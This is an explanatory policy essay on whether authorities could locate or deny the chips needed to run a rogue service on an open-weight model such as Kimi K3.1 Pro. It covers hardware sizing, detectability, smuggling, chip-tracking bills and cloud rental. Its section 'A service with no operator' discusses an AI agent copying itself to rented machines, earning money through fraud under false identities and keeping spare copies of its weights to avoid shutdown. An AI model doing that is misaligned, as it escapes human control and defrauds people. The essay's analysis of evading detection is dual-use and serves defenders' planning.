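No AI company can cut off an operator who has a copy of a capable model, and foreign police can't raid an operator whose government protects them. But the operator still needs accelerators. Booters, darknet markets and spam hosts ran on cheap, common machines, so their history is little help in judging whether authorities could find scarce accelerators or keep an operator from getting them. That depends mostly on how many chips such a service would need.

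### How good the copy could be

The best model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far it trails the best closed models available to the public by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

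Other measurements are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on a leaderboard based on how real users' tasks turned out, but ranked only 13th overall.

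Whether a rogue service's model is three months or ten behind the best may not matter much. A model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one comes out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. The gap is most useful to defenders, who have a few months to find and repair weaknesses with a stronger model.

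A thief who stole the weights of a leading company's newest model would have a model as capable as the company's own, and perhaps one the public had never used, but might need the company's private software to run it. There would be few copies at first, so police who found the thief quickly might recover all of them, whereas an open-weight model is copied too widely for that within hours of its release.

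### Why nobody can recall the weights

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, so that others could run it independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If Hugging Face removed the model, newcomers would have to look for it elsewhere, but every existing copy would still work. The model fits on a two-terabyte drive, and anyone who has it can pass it on. Unlike Emotet or Qakbot, a file of weights never contacts a server, so Moonshot and the police have no way to send an order to delete it.

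Removing a model might still help in the first few hours. The file would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so few people would have a complete copy before then. After that, removal would mainly inconvenience people who haven't downloaded it yet.

### The memory a large model needs

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators that run it. The memory they take up, in bytes, is:

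parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

One trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB in total, so the weights would fill less than half of it.

K3.1 Pro is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. These would take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each, but the file is 1,561 GB because some parts of the model use more bits, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, which rents out accelerators. Eight Nvidia B200 chips have 1,536 GB of memory in total, which is 25 GB too little. Eight of the newer B300 chips have 2,304 GB, which leaves 743 GB of working memory, mostly for keeping track of conversations in progress.

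The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to the model card for its predecessor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This makes it fast for its size but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

Self-hosting Kimi K3 is easier than Moonshot's hardware recommendation suggests. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. But Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a company with no special arrangement with Moonshot served the model from its release, in one setup using two eight-chip B300 servers. K3.1 Pro runs on a single server of that kind.

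Older chips run the model much more slowly. Four servers with 32 H100 chips can hold it, but Spheron cites one such setup that produced only 14 tokens a second across four requests. In Spheron's own test, a single B300 server running K3.1 Pro produced 2,073 tokens a second across 64 requests. The number of requests explains part of that difference, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* also found that H200 chips produced about 70 tokens a second each, compared with at least 2,900 for the chips in Nvidia's GB300 system. An operator without the newest chips would probably have to use a smaller model.

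### How many users one server could support

Sixty-four requests at 2,073 tokens a second get about 32 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read. But a server can have many more than 64 users, because people spend most of their time reading and typing. If it can handle C requests at once, each answer takes L seconds and each user pauses for T seconds between answers, the number of people who can use it at the same time is:

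N = C × (1 + T/L)

Openzeka (2026), a Turkish seller of Nvidia hardware, used this formula to estimate that one B300 server running Kimi K3 could support 427 people at once. It assumed 45-second pauses and answers of only 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. At Spheron's speed, a more realistic answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 31 seconds. With the same pauses, the server could support 64 × (1 + 45/31), or about 157 people. Assuming one subscriber in 20 is online at the busiest time, one server could support about 3,100 subscribers.

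AI agents work through long tasks by themselves, without the pauses human users take to read replies, so a server handling 64 requests at once could run only about 64 agents continuously.

| Servers | Chips | Chat subscribers | Agents working continuously | Rent per month | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3,100 | 64 | $39,000 | 18 kW |
| 10 | 80 | 31,000 | 640 | $390,000 | 180 kW |
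| 100 | 800 | 310,000 | 6,400 | $3.9 million | 1.8 MW |

The estimated numbers of users could easily be several times too high or too low. Long documents take up more working memory, and Kimi K3's hidden reasoning before each answer uses extra tokens, so a server might support fewer users than estimated. But the total speed of Openzeka's server was still rising when the test stopped at 64 requests, so an operator could serve more customers if they tolerated slower answers.

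The rent figure is based on Spheron's price on 12 November 2026, which was $53.92 an hour for eight B300 chips ($6.74 per chip) that the owner can take back without notice. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* uses much lower prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour, or about $13,000 to $17,000 a month for a server. Those prices come from a cost model built for August benchmarks, but an operator who needs a server now has to pay current prices. Buying a server would cost several hundred thousand dollars.

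One server would therefore have been enough for all 2,300 users that Kriminal, the reseller of Grok, claimed to have. At Spheron's price, a full server costs about $12.50 per subscriber per month, almost as much as Kriminal's cheapest plan. Moonshot lawfully sells the same model's answers for $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Spheron's cost was $6.65 per million with the server busy, and would be about twice that if the server were idle half the time. A self-hosted rogue service would struggle to compete on price, so it would have to offer something Moonshot doesn't, such as a version without safeguards.

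### What a satellite or an electricity meter could show

An eight-chip B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load. Allowing another 30% for cooling brings that to about 18 kilowatts, as much as 15 average American homes. Ten servers would use 180 kilowatts, less than the 285 kilowatts or so that a large supermarket averages, assuming 50,000 square feet and a typical 50 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year. A hundred servers would use only about as much as a large hospital.

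Satellite images can reveal a new data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts, because it needs large halls, rows of cooling equipment and often its own substation. But a hundred servers would fit in about 25 racks on one floor of an ordinary warehouse. A thermal image might show that the warehouse has a warm roof, but bakeries and cold stores also have warm roofs.

Electricity records are more useful, since a warehouse that uses 1.8 megawatts day and night is unusual. Police have found indoor cannabis farms from suspicious electricity use. But a cryptocurrency mine uses power in a similar pattern, so investigators would still need someone to look inside. The records don't help if the power company is in a country that won't share them, or if the operator rents space in a large data centre. In a 10-megawatt building, one server adds less than 0.2% to the bill.

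Internet traffic would reveal even less. At about four characters per token, a server generating 2,073 tokens a second would send out roughly 8 kilobytes of text a second. A hundred busy servers would send out less than one megabyte a second, about as much data as one high-definition film stream.

If these estimates are roughly right, authorities have little chance of finding a service of this size from its physical traces. They would have to start with a customer, a payment, a supplier or an informant, as they did with the older targets, and could then use electricity records to confirm a suspicion.

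### Export limits and smuggled chips

If authorities can't find the machines, they can try to stop the operator from getting them. America bars the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips, known as Blackwell, to China. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, cites a February Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. A month later, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

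In a 2025 report published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A rogue service with a hundred servers would need 800 chips, or about 0.6% of the middle estimate. Export controls that stopped 95% of this smuggling would seriously hinder a company trying to train a leading model but still let through enough chips for several large rogue services.

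The controls could still raise chip prices and push operators towards older chips, which run the largest models badly. They also make it harder to replace hardware after a raid. But they work slowly against an operator who already has the hardware. At a hypothetical failure rate of 5% a year, 86% of the chips would still work after three years, even if the operator could replace none of them.

Chinese-made chips may weaken the controls further. Yicai's *摩尔线程完成3万亿级参数Kimi-K3.1 Pro适配 支持文本与图片推理* (2026) reports that the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads got K3.1 Pro running on its own accelerators as soon as Moonshot released it. The company described basic text and image answers but gave no speeds, so its chips may still be too slow for a busy service, though a small private one wouldn't need much speed.

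### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters of advanced chips to have a way of checking whether the chips have been diverted. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists audits, certificates from American companies and location checks by "ping" as acceptable methods.

In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip replies to a server in Frankfurt within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres. A reply from Vladivostok, more than 8,000 kilometres away, would take at least 80 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than the signal. The reply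 must also carry a secret that only that chip holds, because otherwise another chip could answer for it.

The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, one of the association's members, privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* notes that Nvidia had already announced technology that could meet some of the requirements, which makes Foster's account plausible.

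The bill was not law at the start of December 2026. Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. In July the chip bills' supporters had expected the Senate version to include it and two others, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip measures on 3 December.

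Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it would do little about chips already abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the checks and applies them to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An earlier text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required the check before the chip moved. Neither version would cover a chip that stays in a rogue operator's warehouse. An operator who sold the chip would be supposed to add a check, but is unlikely to do so. Rehman also notes that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give a dishonest owner time to move anything incriminating off-site before the inspectors arrive.

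Locating a chip doesn't switch it off, either. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the sentence it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring one. Either way, an operator whose chip failed a check could keep using it and could probably block the pings too. The authorities would then know that the chip was missing, but not where it was.

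The bill is meant to catch chips that go to the wrong country, which leaves a bigger gap in finding the hardware behind a copied model. A chip that stays in an approved data centre in Germany or Malaysia will pass every check, whatever model it runs.

### Renting instead of buying

An operator who can't or doesn't want to buy the newest chips can rent them. Renting is also the quickest way to recover from a takedown. Spheron estimates that it takes about 50 minutes to get Kimi K3 working on rented H100 servers, and most of that is download time. An operator with a copy of the weights, money and a second account might be back online in an hour.

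The difficulty is finding available machines. One afternoon, Spheron saw rental prices for H100 chips double, while offers of guaranteed H100, H200 and B300 machines disappeared from its listings. When supply is short, an operator who rents could plausibly be delayed by days, but probably not by the month it might take to buy new hardware.

Cloud companies are well placed to stop a rogue service because they can switch off machines they own, but they have to know which customer to cut off. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The three bills expected in the defence bill concern chips and chipmaking equipment, so they would not obviously require such checks.

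Identity checks would make it harder to open a new account after each closure and would give investigators a name to follow, but they would do less against a front company with real documents. An order for one server also would not stand out. Rules that apply only to customers who rent thousands of chips, as a company training a leading model does, would miss every service in the table above, though several of the largest combined might reach the threshold.

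| Control | Legal status | Effect on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Export limits | In force | Little, except that replacements are harder to get |
| Location checks | In a bill that Congress is still negotiating | Little, unless the owner installs them or resells the chip lawfully |
| Cloud identity checks | Proposed by the US in 2024 and still not final a year later | Apply to any chip a cloud company rents out |
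| Rewards for informants | Passed by the Senate in May 2026 | Apply to any smuggled chip that somebody knows about |

The last of these, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people for credible reports of smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The bill still needed the House's approval after the Senate passed it. Rewards suit this problem because the people who delivered a server, installed it and pay for its electricity know about it even if satellites can't pick it out. Investigators were able to shut down Silk Road and Hansa partly because of what insiders knew or wrote down.

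### A service with no operator

An AI agent might one day run such a service itself, or copy itself to rented machines and pursue its own goals. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable agents doing this on a large scale.

Hardware costs would not be much of a barrier. Spheron charges $39,000 a month for a server that runs 64 agents, so each agent would have to earn about $600 a month to cover its share. A capable agent could probably earn that from fraud or even ordinary programming work, but it would have to do so reliably while opening accounts and receiving payments under false identities.

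Several measures that worked on human operators would fail. Police couldn't arrest the agent, wait for it to go on holiday or frighten it into quitting. It might not advertise or have customers, in which case investigators couldn't make a test purchase. If it kept spare copies of its weights in several places, seizing one server would not shut it down.

But the agent would still depend on other people's property. The people who own the building, maintain the machines and accept the agent's money can each refuse once they know who the customer is. Cloud companies could close its accounts and exchanges could freeze its cryptocurrency without first identifying a person responsible. If the agent hired helpers, they could inform on it. These measures would probably work against a few dozen servers in cooperative countries, but much less well against thousands spread across countries that didn't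 want to help.

RAND, an American research organisation, considered that worse case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). It looked at setting off nuclear explosions high above the earth to create electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and releasing another AI to hunt the rogue one. None of these looked dependable, and the first two would do enormous damage to everybody. It would be far better to cut off a rogue agent while it still had to rent its first few machines.

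### Running the model at home

A common objection is that closing a service is pointless if its customers can run the same model at home, and for small models this is largely true. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Customers who want spam, simple malicious code or fake nudes may need nothing larger, and once they have the model file they can run it without a service.

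This is not yet true of the largest models. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 GB of memory, so K3.1 Pro would need 49 of them for the weights alone. A patient user could keep the weights on a fast disk and load only the 104 billion parameters needed for each token, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. A disk that reads 7 GB a second would take over 7 seconds per token, or about 37 minutes for a 300-token answer. Keeping the most-used parameters in memory would speed this up, but the model's hidden reasoning would slow it down again.

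Home use also takes some skill and a few thousand dollars of equipment, which would put off many people who now pay $13 a month. But someone planning a serious attack could wait overnight for an answer, or rent a server for $54 an hour and run the model without sharing it. A few hours' rental would look like any other customer's, so the cloud company would have little reason to ask what it was for.

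Hardware limits are therefore most useful against models that are both dangerous and too large to run at home. They may not restrict any particular ability for long. If a later model with 30 billion parameters can do what K3.1 Pro does now, anyone with a gaming computer will be able to run it.
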